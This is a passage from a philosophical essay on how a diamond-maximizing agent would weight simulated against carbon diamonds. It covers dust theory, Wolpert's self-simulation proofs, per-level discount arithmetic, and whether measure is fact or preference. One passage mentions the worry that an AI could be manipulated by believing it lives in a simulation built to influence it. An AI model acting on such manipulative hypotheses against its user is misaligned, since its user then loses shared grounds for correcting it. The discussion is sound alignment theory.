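Müller's theory is about what agents experience, and it does not give a number of diamonds. An agent that maximized its chance of seeing diamonds would face the webcam problem again. A better translation is to count the diamonds in the world that best explains the agent's self state, as long as the agent can influence them. This includes carbon diamonds in the agent's surroundings. A closed simulation of 1,000 diamonds only displays a world that exists mathematically anyway, so the agent should make the carbon diamond. If the simulation is open, its diamonds depend on the agent's world in much the same way as the carbon diamond does, and the theory gives no reason to ignore them. It also does not specify how much a simulated diamond counts relative to a carbon one.

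The theory also cannot assign a diamond to a world of its own, because Müller's theorem connects a pattern to a world only when the pattern is complex, and a perfect crystal's pattern is not complex. The crystal's pattern might still qualify as a self state, since self states can be any patterns, conscious or not.

McQueen, in his joint paper with Müller, objects that it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. If selves are real things that jump from one state to another, then a friend who makes an unlikely jump leaves behind a body with no self in it. If selves are only chains of related states, something has to link the states, and the theory has removed the physical world that usually does so. Müller replies that the theory needs only self states and the chances of moving between them, and that quantum theory is useful even though physicists disagree about what its probabilities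 mean. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's predictions, but an agent that wants to treat the probabilities as amounts of diamond would still need to know what they are amounts of.

### Dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes these ideas to an extreme. A simulated man called Paul Durham experiments on himself. A computer calculates the moments of his life at longer and longer intervals, then in different places and out of order. He notices no difference, and concludes that his experience assembles itself from its pieces wherever they occur, so random events scattered through the universe like dust would do just as well as a computer. On this "dust theory", switching off a simulation has no effect on anyone inside it. Müller notes the parallel with his own view.

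The early stages of the experiment are much less radical than the conclusion, because each state still depends on earlier ones when the work is delayed or moved elsewhere. Random events do not depend on one another in this way. The dust theory does not require states to be causally connected and allows any labelling of them, so it holds that every rock already runs every simulation, which Putnam's critics regard as absurd.

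Egan considers the orderliness of our universe strong evidence against the dust theory. If every arrangement of dust produced experiences, far more of those experiences should be chaotic, with just enough order for an observer to exist. Müller's probabilities avoid this problem because they are higher for orderly futures. The dust theory has no probabilities or other weights, so an agent that accepts it and values simulated diamonds has no reason to prefer 1,000 of them to none.

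## Weights along chains of nested simulations

A simple way to weight diamonds by level is to multiply a diamond's value by some fraction for each simulation between it and the base level. An agent must be able to count those simulations to do this, so it needs a relation "A simulates B", which holds when a computer in world A directly runs a simulation of world B. If the relation meets three conditions, it gives every world exactly one depth.

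1. No world has more than one host.
2. No chain of simulations leads back to a world already in the chain.
3. Anyone who goes from a world to its host, then to the host's host, and so on, eventually reaches a world with no host.

The base level has depth 0, and every other world is one level deeper than its host. The first condition matters because a world with one host at depth 0 and another at depth 4 could be at depth 1 or depth 5. The third condition implies the second, but loops and endless chains cause different problems. In a loop, counting back through the hosts returns to the same worlds and never ends. In an endless chain, every world has a host, just as every negative whole number has a smaller one, so no world has depth 0.

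### How a universe could simulate itself

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, formally defines what it means for one universe to simulate another. He divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which change together in discrete steps by a deterministic rule. Universe V simulates universe V′ if, for any starting state of V′ and any number of steps, V has some starting state from which its computer will eventually halt with the resulting state of V′ in its memory.

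Wolpert uses two assumptions. The physical Church-Turing thesis holds for a universe if a program can compute its function g. The reverse thesis holds if the universe contains a computer that can run every program, which requires memory that can grow without limit. Any universe that satisfies the reverse thesis can simulate any universe that satisfies the physical Church-Turing thesis, because its computer can run the program that computes the simulated universe's g.

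A universe that satisfies both should therefore be able to simulate itself. But its computer would have to simulate a computer that was simulating a computer, apparently without end. Wolpert gets around this with Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can use its own complete code as data. For any computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e whose output is

e(x) = Q(x, e) for every x.

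Wolpert chooses a number of steps, Δt, and lets Q be the function that gives the universe's state at that time. The theorem then supplies a program n* with

n*(w) = g(Δt, w, n*).

The computer starts with n* in its memory and reads the state of its environment, w. It then computes the state of the whole universe at step Δt, including its own memory while running n*.

A computer can calculate a past state of the universe that contains it in finite time, because it finishes after the step it is calculating. A computer working out the universe's state at step 1,000 might finish at step 5,000, and its output would include its own half-finished work from step 1,000. It couldn't have finished by step 1,000, because its memory would then have had to hold a full description of itself and its environment, which is longer than the memory's contents.

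The delay implies that no finite run contains infinitely many completed layers, although Wolpert writes of an infinite regress of copies of you, each inside the last. In the example, the simulated computer has only reached step 1,000, so it hasn't finished a simulation of its own. Wolpert also describes a computer that repeatedly works out the state the universe had at the end of the previous round. Each round adds a layer, so there are only finitely many at any time.

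Wolpert's definition is also very broad. It requires the computer to be isolated early on, which prevents it from doing nothing until step Δt and then copying down the state of its surroundings. But the computer can still count until Δt and only then start calculating. An agent that values simulated diamonds may not want to count either method as running the whole history.

### Is there still a base level?

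Wolpert draws a graph with an arrow from each universe to every universe it can simulate. If all the universes satisfy both assumptions, each has an arrow to every universe, including itself, so the graph has no levels. He also proves that simulation is transitive, so the base level counts as simulating a world two levels down. He describes universes with several hosts, and aliens who simulate us while we simulate them. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), which announced the paper's journal publication, says the result erases the hierarchy of "higher" and "lower" realities under certain assumptions, but treats closed loops as an open question.

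These arrows show what universes can simulate, but a weighting by level depends on what their computers are actually running. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson similarly distinguishes whether a computer could simulate physics from whether one is doing so.

Wolpert's argument about the length of the computer's memory also suggests a limit on loops of actual simulations. If A's computer contained a full, uncompressed description of B's present state, and B's computer contained such a description of A's, each state would have to be longer than the other. Simulations with a delay avoid this contradiction. Wolpert suggests that a chain of them could "spiral", arriving at a copy of the first world that is indistinguishable from it but runs at a different speed.

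Even when a universe simulates itself, there can still be an outermost computer that nobody is simulating, so it still makes sense to ask how deep a particular run is. But a world's laws and history don't determine its depth, because the same history can occur at the base level and inside a computer. Wolpert concludes that all the copies of you are you and that it is meaningless to ask which is real, but his proofs show only that the histories match.

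Nobody seems to have published a direct criticism of the proofs, but some papers reject an assumption behind them. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that physical reality includes truths no algorithm can capture, so no computer could simulate our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidability limits what people can know about the universe, not what the universe can do. Showing that simulation is impossible would require a physical process that has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has found one. This reply is convincing because a laptop can calculate the next step of the Game of Life even though some questions about what will eventually happen in it are undecidable.

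Limited resources are a more practical obstacle. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, uses the link between information and energy to argue that it is nearly impossible for us to be living in a simulation. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no one could simulate a universe from within it, partly because the top computer would have to supply the resources for every level below it. Wolpert's delay answers this objection only for a computer with unlimited time and memory, and he doesn't claim that our universe can provide one.

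### A discount for each level

The following numbers are illustrations, not anyone's proposal. Every world hosts n simulations, and each simulation counts λ times as much as its host. There are n^d worlds at depth d, each with weight λ^d, so the total is

1 + nλ + (nλ)² + (nλ)³ + … = 1 / (1 − nλ), provided nλ < 1.

With n = 3 and λ = 0.25, the total is 4.

| Depth | Worlds | Weight of each | Weight of the level | Share of the total |
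|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 14% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0156 | 0.4219 | 11% |
| 4 and below | Infinitely many | 0.0039 or less | 1.2656 | 32% |

The base level keeps a quarter of the weight despite having infinitely many simulations below it. But the result depends heavily on n. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a simulated 23rd century that runs thousands of simulations of the 22nd, each of which runs thousands of the 21st. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.25, each level weighs 250 times as much as the one above it, and the total is infinite if the chain never ends. If the chain stops at depth 2, the total is 62,751, and the deepest level has 99.6% of it. The agent would then care almost exclusively about the most deeply nested diamonds, which is presumably not the purpose of a discount.

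The total is finite only if λ is less than 1/n, so a safe discount depends on how many simulations people run. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) offers a possible way to connect λ and n, because it assumes that a civilization divides its computing power among its simulations, leaving each with less to spend on simulations of its own. If every world devotes a fraction f of its computing power to n simulations, and each simulation's weight is its share, then λ = f/n and the total is 1/(1 − f) for any n. With f = 0.1, the total is about 1.11. This gives λ a physical basis, but it counts the same hardware again at every level it supports.

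Limited computing power might also end the chain. Wolpert rejects the common argument that each level must be computationally weaker than the one above. He is right about which functions a computer can calculate with unlimited time and memory, but a finite machine at the base level still has to perform all the computation. If its memory holds 10⁴⁰ bits, and each world divides its memory among 1,000 simulations, a world at depth 6 has 10²² bits. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, so at 100 bits per atom, that world couldn't store a description of one.

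### Loops and extra hosts

A discount can still give definite weights when worlds simulate each other in a loop. Let A be the base level, with a weight of 1 in its own right, and let A and B simulate each other. If each world also receives a quarter of its host's weight, then

a = 1 + b/4 and b = a/4.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 1 + a/16, so a = 16/15, b = 4/15, and the total is 4/3. If each world ran five copies of the other, the same method would give a = −16/9, an impossible answer that arises because the underlying sum is infinite.

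The equations don't show which world is the base level, because the 1 in the first equation is an assumption. Moving the 1 to the second equation swaps the two weights. Removing the 1 leaves a = a/16, so both worlds have a weight of 0, however many diamonds they contain. If both equations include a 1, each world has a weight of 4/3 and the two are on the same level.

If a world has several hosts, an account must also specify how to combine the weights they give it. For example, a world with one host at depth 0 and another at depth 2 could receive the sum of 0.25 and about 0.016, or only the larger amount. This is the earlier question of whether two runs of a computation count for more than one, and a discount for depth doesn't answer it.

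### One simulation inside another

In the fourth test case, a computer at the base level simulates a middle world, and a computer in the middle world simulates an inner world with 1,000 diamonds. On Chalmers's account, the base hardware can implement the inner world. The hardware's circuits store the simulated computer's memory, and that memory stores the inner atoms. If changing the right circuits changes an atom, and the inner world then responds as its laws require, the inner simulation is as genuine as one run directly on the base hardware. McCabe, in *Universe creation on a computer*, would deny that either simulation contains a world, because he thinks a digital simulation is only a physical process in the computer's components. That would make λ zero at every level.

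With λ = 0.25, the inner diamonds are worth 62.5 carbon diamonds. If the agent ran the inner program directly on the base hardware, they would be worth 250. The agent should therefore remove the middle world, even if the inner program goes through the same states and uses the same amount of hardware either way. It is hard to see why someone who cares about diamonds should care whether the middle world is there.

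Virtual machines strengthen this objection. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer so that other programs can run on it. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* notes that people already nest them several levels deep. Running a diamond simulation inside two extra virtual machines would divide its value by 16. A defender could count only the layers that contain worlds, but would then have to specify how much a layer must contain, besides a computer, to count as a world.

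Nesting does make failure more likely in practice. If each level has a 1% chance of failing and ruining everything inside it, the inner simulation succeeds about 98% of the time and produces 980 diamonds on average. An agent that maximizes expected diamonds already takes this risk into account, so it needs no separate discount for nesting.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism does not discount the inner diamonds for their level. The universal distribution gives them less weight the more bits it takes to locate the inner computer, and the speed prior also reduces their weight as running time increases. Both reductions vary with the details of the simulations, so neither amounts to a fixed λ per level.

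A fixed λ has the advantage that an agent can choose between diamonds in its own world and simulated ones without knowing its own depth. An agent in the middle world that compares a diamond in the inner world with one in its own gets a ratio of λ² to λ, which is the same as the ratio of λ to 1 at the base level. Most other rules lack this advantage. If a diamond at depth d had weight 1/(d + 1), an agent at the base level would prefer two diamonds in its own world to three simulated ones, because the simulated ones would be worth only 1.5. An agent at depth 9 would prefer the three simulated ones, which would be worth 3/11 against 2/10. This is a good reason for making the discount the same at each level, but it doesn't determine the value of λ, and λ = 1 works as well as any other.

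### Where one is and what one values

In his simulation argument of 2003, Bostrom considers civilizations advanced enough to simulate their ancestors in detail. He argues that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The third follows if simulated people greatly outnumber the others, because Bostrom counts everyone with experiences like ours equally. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) writes the probability of being simulated as

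number of simulated people / (number of simulated people + number of real people).

The paper calls this formula naive and proposes a calculation based on algorithmic probability instead. A chain that stops at depth 3 with n = 3 contains 40 worlds. If the worlds have equal populations with similar experiences, the formula gives each person a 97.5% chance of being in a simulation.

Wolpert objects that infinitely many universes can't all have equal probabilities, just as the infinite row of vaults couldn't have equal weights. This affects counts of all possible universes, but not a count of people in one finite history. He also objects that if a universe simulates itself, it is unclear how many copies of us to count. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a more general criticism. No physical process randomly places you in either a real person or an identical simulation, so the paper argues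 that counting them equally is permissible but not rationally required.

Even if equal counting is the right way to estimate which world one is in, it doesn't determine what to value. Two agents in the 40 worlds might both be 97.5% sure that they are simulated. One values only diamonds at the base level, and the other values all diamonds equally. Each can make one diamond from the carbon around it or run a simulation containing 1,000. The first agent should make the one diamond, because that diamond has a 2.5% chance of being at the base level and the simulated ones have no chance. The second should run the simulation. If both agents became certain that they were at the base level, neither would have reason to change its choice.

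## Is the weighting a fact or a preference?

When two agents agree about which world they are probably in but weight diamonds differently, it is unclear what they disagree about. A measure such as the universal distribution may describe how much each diamond exists, in which case at least one agent has the wrong weights. It may instead describe only how much an agent cares about each diamond, and then neither agent is mistaken.

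Dai draws this distinction in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world. He considers four things these weights could mean.

1. Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
3. Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights are those degrees.
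4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are how much I care about each one.

Dai finds something arbitrary in all four. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. The universal distribution, for example, contains information about which universal machine somebody chose. Evolution might have built useful information into our genes, but if evolution is a kind of learning process, it needs starting weights too. Dai leans towards the view that the weights express caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this may just add another hard problem about values to the existing ones.

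Dai was less sure when he raised the question with Christiano, who had used UDASSA to argue that a simulation counts twice as much on a computer twice as thick. Dai asked whether the measure was an objective amount of existence or an amount of caring, and said he was still going back and forth. If it is an amount of existence, an agent has to accept that the thick computer contains more of the simulation, but if it is an amount of caring, the agent can refuse to give that simulation more weight. Dai pointed out that human values are probably complicated, so a measure of caring need not be as simple as possible or match the universal distribution exactly.

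### Dividing weight from value

The case for treating the weights as preferences can be set out as an argument.

1. No observation can separate two weightings that differ only in how they divide weight among worlds the agent never observes.
2. The agent's choices depend only on the weight of each world multiplied by the value of what happens there.
3. Any change in a world's weight can be cancelled by an opposite change in the value of what happens there.
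4. So neither observations nor choices determine how much of the product is existence and how much is caring, and the division is a convention.

An agent ranks an action a by the sum of wᵢ × vᵢ(a) over all worlds i, where wᵢ is the weight of world i and vᵢ(a) is the value of a in that world. Multiplying wᵢ by any positive number and dividing vᵢ by the same number leaves the sum unchanged.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Value of a diamond in A | Value of a diamond in B | Product in A | Product in B |
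|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first agent thinks A is nine times as real as B. The second thinks they are equally real but values diamonds in A nine times as much. Both would give up as many as nine diamonds in B for one in A, and they would make the same choice in every other trade. Similarly, the actions of Arbital's agent that believed only in classical atoms could not show whether it thought diamonds made of quarks were impossible or worthless.

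One objection is that the second agent isn't a diamond maximizer. If every diamond has the same value by definition, the agent's choices reveal its weights. This is the usual way to infer probabilities from bets, and it requires a prize that is worth the same whatever happens. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) shows that such a prize is hard to find. Someone who thinks hyperinflation has a 10% chance might still refuse a bet that pays ten dollars if it happens, because ten dollars would then be worth very little. Matolcsi's best candidate for a stable prize is a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. This prize works for bets on rain or inflation, but not for bets on whether we are in a simulation, because the planet could appear inside the simulation or outside it.

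Diamonds have the same defect as the planet, because measuring a simulated world's weight by betting diamonds requires already knowing that a diamond inside it is worth as much as one outside.

Matolcsi also shows that the value of copies can affect the odds. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers toss a fair coin and wake a sleeping woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two options.

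If two identical, forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, the heads bet is worth ½ of a chocolate on average and the random one is worth ½p + ½(2p), so p = 1/3. If having the experience twice is no better than having it once, the random bet is worth the chance of getting at least one chocolate:

½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½, which gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

The same calculation applies to a computer that runs a diamond simulation once or twice. An agent that counts identical runs separately would use odds of 1/3, and one that counts them once would use 0.382, although they agree about the coin and the computer.

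The argument does not fully support its last step. It shows only that an agent can always act without knowing how the product divides. There could still be a fact about how much each world exists, even if nobody could discover or use it.

### Predictions that can fail

In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) imagined two universes with identical histories up to an experiment. Universe A has measure 0.9 and universe B has measure 0.1. The result will be "a" in A and "b" in B, and before the experiment someone offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". Most people would accept, but Dai argued that accepting assumes you care more about universes with more measure. You could rationally refuse if you cared only about what happens in B, perhaps even if B had no measure.

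Finney replied that measure is also supposed to determine what you are likely to experience. Someone who bets on "b" will probably see "a" and lose the money. If measure had no connection with experience, it would be a meaningless number, and a theory on which all universes exist could not predict anything.

Dai answered that in a single universe, people who cared only about unlikely outcomes would soon die out. But if both universes exist, the person who bets on "b" does well in the universe he cares about, just as Finney does well in his. Finney thought this symmetry fails because we are more likely to find ourselves in the universe with more measure.

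Finney then considered two simulated worlds. He thought that typing 0.9 and 0.1 into a file would change nothing for their inhabitants, but that running one world nine times as often as the other plausibly would. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much about that world.

The dispute came up again in the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. One commenter asked why, if weights are only preferences, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai doubted that anybody has such preferences. He asked whether the commenter would start buying lottery tickets after seeing a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, he argued, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter said that wishing had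 never worked in the past, which seemed to show that one simple world is the real one. Dai suggested that this might be what it feels like to be an algorithm that cares more about simple worlds.

Finney's side seems stronger for an agent's own future. People make predictions, some of which fail, and describing every failure as a visit to a world one cared about less is strained. But a diamond maximizer also cares about diamonds that neither it nor anyone else will observe. Dai had noted that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see, so an agent can care about things outside its own experience.

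Suppose an agent gives weight 0.6 to a base-level world, 0.3 to a perfect simulation of that world, and 0.1 to a world where its next observation would be different. It expects the usual observation with 90% confidence. If it swaps the 0.6 and the 0.3, it makes the same prediction, but it goes from believing that its diamonds are probably carbon to believing that they probably aren't. Later observations can test the total of 0.9, but not how the agent divides it between the two worlds.

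A defender of objective measure could argue that we should extend a rule that works for observations to everything else. Christiano argued similarly about quantum probabilities that a rule for locating observers would be very complicated if it changed for one particular experiment, so we should expect the Born rule to continue for the same reason we expect the laws of physics to. A weighting that follows the universal distribution for everything we observe and some other rule for everything else would also take longer to state. Favoring the simpler rule is good advice when a future observation might reveal the exception. For diamonds that nobody will ever observe, the argument amounts to preferring the simpler weighting, and the two sides disagree about whether simplicity is a guide to what exists or just a preference.

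### Adding everything up instead

*PSA* (2026), a post, finds both positions unsatisfactory. Objective simplicity priors have the problems with locators and universal machines already described, while measures of caring seem unmotivated, because what exists shouldn't depend on what anyone wants. The post proposes doing without a measure. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's work on hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers so that infinity plus one is larger than infinity. An agent could then add up everything it cares about in all possible worlds, and one more thing it values, such as a diamond, would always increase the total.

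The post acknowledges that the result of an infinite sum would depend on the order of its terms. For diamonds, this brings the weighting problem back. Suppose there are infinitely many carbon diamonds and infinitely many simulated ones, and an agent counts along a list of them up to some infinite number N. If the list alternates between the two kinds, half of the N diamonds are carbon. If the same diamonds are listed in a repeating pattern of two carbon and one simulated, two-thirds are carbon.

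The post suggests that a universal machine might supply a principled order, which would probably restore some version of the simplicity prior. Without such an order, the proposal also has trouble with the earlier example of two programs, one of which makes the agent's body do the opposite of what the agent decides. If each diamond counts once, the total is one whatever the agent decides, even with hyperreal numbers.

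### Whether manifest facts are objective

Infra-Bayesian physicalism seems to avoid the problem because it has no measure of existence. A fact about a program is either manifest or not. But the bridge transform starts from an agent's hypothesis, so Kosoy and Appel asked whether there is an objective answer to which programs the world runs.

They gave one consideration on each side. The transform makes manifest every fact an agent knows, which suggests that being manifest just means being known to the agent. But the agent's knowledge is part of the physical world, so other agents who learn of it should agree about what is manifest.

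Suppose Ann has worked out that program P prints 1, and Bob hasn't. Both look at a lamp that isn't connected to any computer. Ann's hypothesis implies that the world is running P, but Bob's doesn't, and with the 2025 version of the transform he may even be certain that P isn't running. When Bob learns of Ann's calculation, he should change his mind, because her memory would be different if P printed 0. Their disagreement came from Bob's ignorance of Ann, so it doesn't threaten objectivity.

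Kosoy and Appel hoped that someone could turn this into an agreement theorem for physicalist agents. The best-known agreement theorem is by the economist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy and Appel wanted an AI and its user to agree about manifest facts, so that both would try to minimize the same loss. They also wanted to stop the AI from believing hypotheses that its user would be irrational to believe, such as the hypothesis that the AI lives in a simulation that an imagined agent built to manipulate it.

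Nobody seems to have published such a theorem, and it would probably need strong assumptions. Ann and Bob would have to use the same version of the bridge transform, since the two versions give different results even for the disconnected lamp. If the theorem resembled Aumann's, they would also need a common prior, and the theory doesn't yet have a standard one.

Agreeing on all the manifest facts would not settle the weighting. Kosoy told a reader that the loss function is ultimately subjective, and that an agent can have any loss function that satisfies the monotonicity principle. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that a history with a million diamonds and a separate simulation with 1,000 are both real. Ann counts only the best history, while Bob adds the diamonds in both, so Bob would pay to keep the simulation running and Ann wouldn't. In this theory, the weighting is a preference, although what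 exists may be an objective fact.

### Is a digital diamond a diamond?

Chalmers, whose account of implementation excluded the relabelled rock, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data structures in a computer, and not fictions like the objects in a novel. A simulated diamond has effects, such as stopping a simulated drill that hits it, because some physical states in the computer cause others. If he is right, an agent can't avoid choosing weights for simulated diamonds by showing that they aren't real.

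This is convincing, but the crumbs of a simulated cake could also be real digital objects without being actual crumbs. Under Yudkowsky's chemical definition of diamond, an agent at the base level can agree with Chalmers that the digital diamond exists and still give it a weight of 0, just as someone who collects oil paintings can ignore photographs without doubting that they exist.

The definition works less well for an agent that may be simulated. Chalmers holds that if we have always lived in a simulation, the tables around us are still real, though made of bits, and our word "table" has always referred to those digital objects. "Diamond" and even "proton" would then refer to digital things too, so an agent that learned the words here could go on maximizing diamond after finding out that it was simulated.

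But two agents with the same training, in worlds that look the same, would then have different goals if one of them was simulated. The simulated agent's word "diamond" would refer to structures in its host's computer, while the other agent's would refer to carbon. Neither could tell which goal it had. The simulated agent would also have to decide whether diamonds simulated on its own computers count, since they are digital objects made of other digital objects. Chalmers's view makes it harder to dismiss simulated diamonds as nothing, but it gives no rule for comparing them with carbon ones.

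### Disagreement without a mistake

If weights are preferences, "maximize diamonds" is an incomplete goal. Suppose one maximizer gives simulated diamonds a weight of 1/2,000 and another gives them 1/500. Offered either one carbon diamond or a simulation containing 1,000 diamonds, the first values the simulation at 0.5 and takes the carbon diamond, while the second values it at 2 and runs the simulation. They may agree about all the physics and mathematics involved, and no argument about what exists would make them choose the same option.

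Even if the weighting is a preference, some disagreements about it can involve a mistake. Scott Garrabrant, who also treats probabilities as amounts of caring, separates two kinds of belief in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. A terminal belief is a basic weighting, such as caring more about simple worlds. An instrumental belief is one the agent holds because it thinks its terminal beliefs imply it. Garrabrant accepts that terminal beliefs can't be wrong, but instrumental beliefs can be, because the agent may have reasoned badly. He still uses ordinary probabilities for uncertainty about mathematics.

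If the two maximizers use the same universal machine, one that overlooks a short program locating the simulation has made a mistake. An agent also makes a mistake if it thinks a rock implements a program when the rock doesn't meet the agent's own criterion. If the two maximizers started with different universal machines, neither has grounds under Garrabrant's distinction to call the other wrong.

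Some of the permitted weightings are hard to accept. A reader of Garrabrant's post noted that somebody could care only about universes in which God will speak from the heavens tomorrow at 14:15, and so treat the event as certain. The reader disliked this but had no compelling argument against it. A maximizer could likewise care only about worlds that are already full of diamonds, and make hardly any. Dai thinks preferences are not completely arbitrary, because people can change them in response to arguments in moral philosophy. Such arguments may help designers choose the weights before they build a maximizer, but a finished maximizer would have no obvious reason to revise its own.

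Treating the measure as a fact would complete the goal only if we also assumed that measure is a quantity of diamond, and not just a useful number for making predictions. Dai asked why, even if a Great Programmer really were running every program, he should care about each universe in proportion to its share of the running time. A defender could reply that if measure is literally an amount of existence, twice the measure is twice as much diamond, just as two carats are twice as much as one. This reply is coherent, but nobody has shown that the assumption it requires is true.

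Yudkowsky chose diamond as a goal because it seemed to let designers avoid specifying human values. If the weights are preferences, the designers still have to supply some, and the chemical definition of diamond doesn't help them choose. In the earlier example, changing the universal machine moved the weight of a simulated diamond from 2⁻¹⁹⁰ to about 2³⁰, so a programmer who picked a machine for convenience could decide, without noticing, whether the agent makes diamonds or computers.
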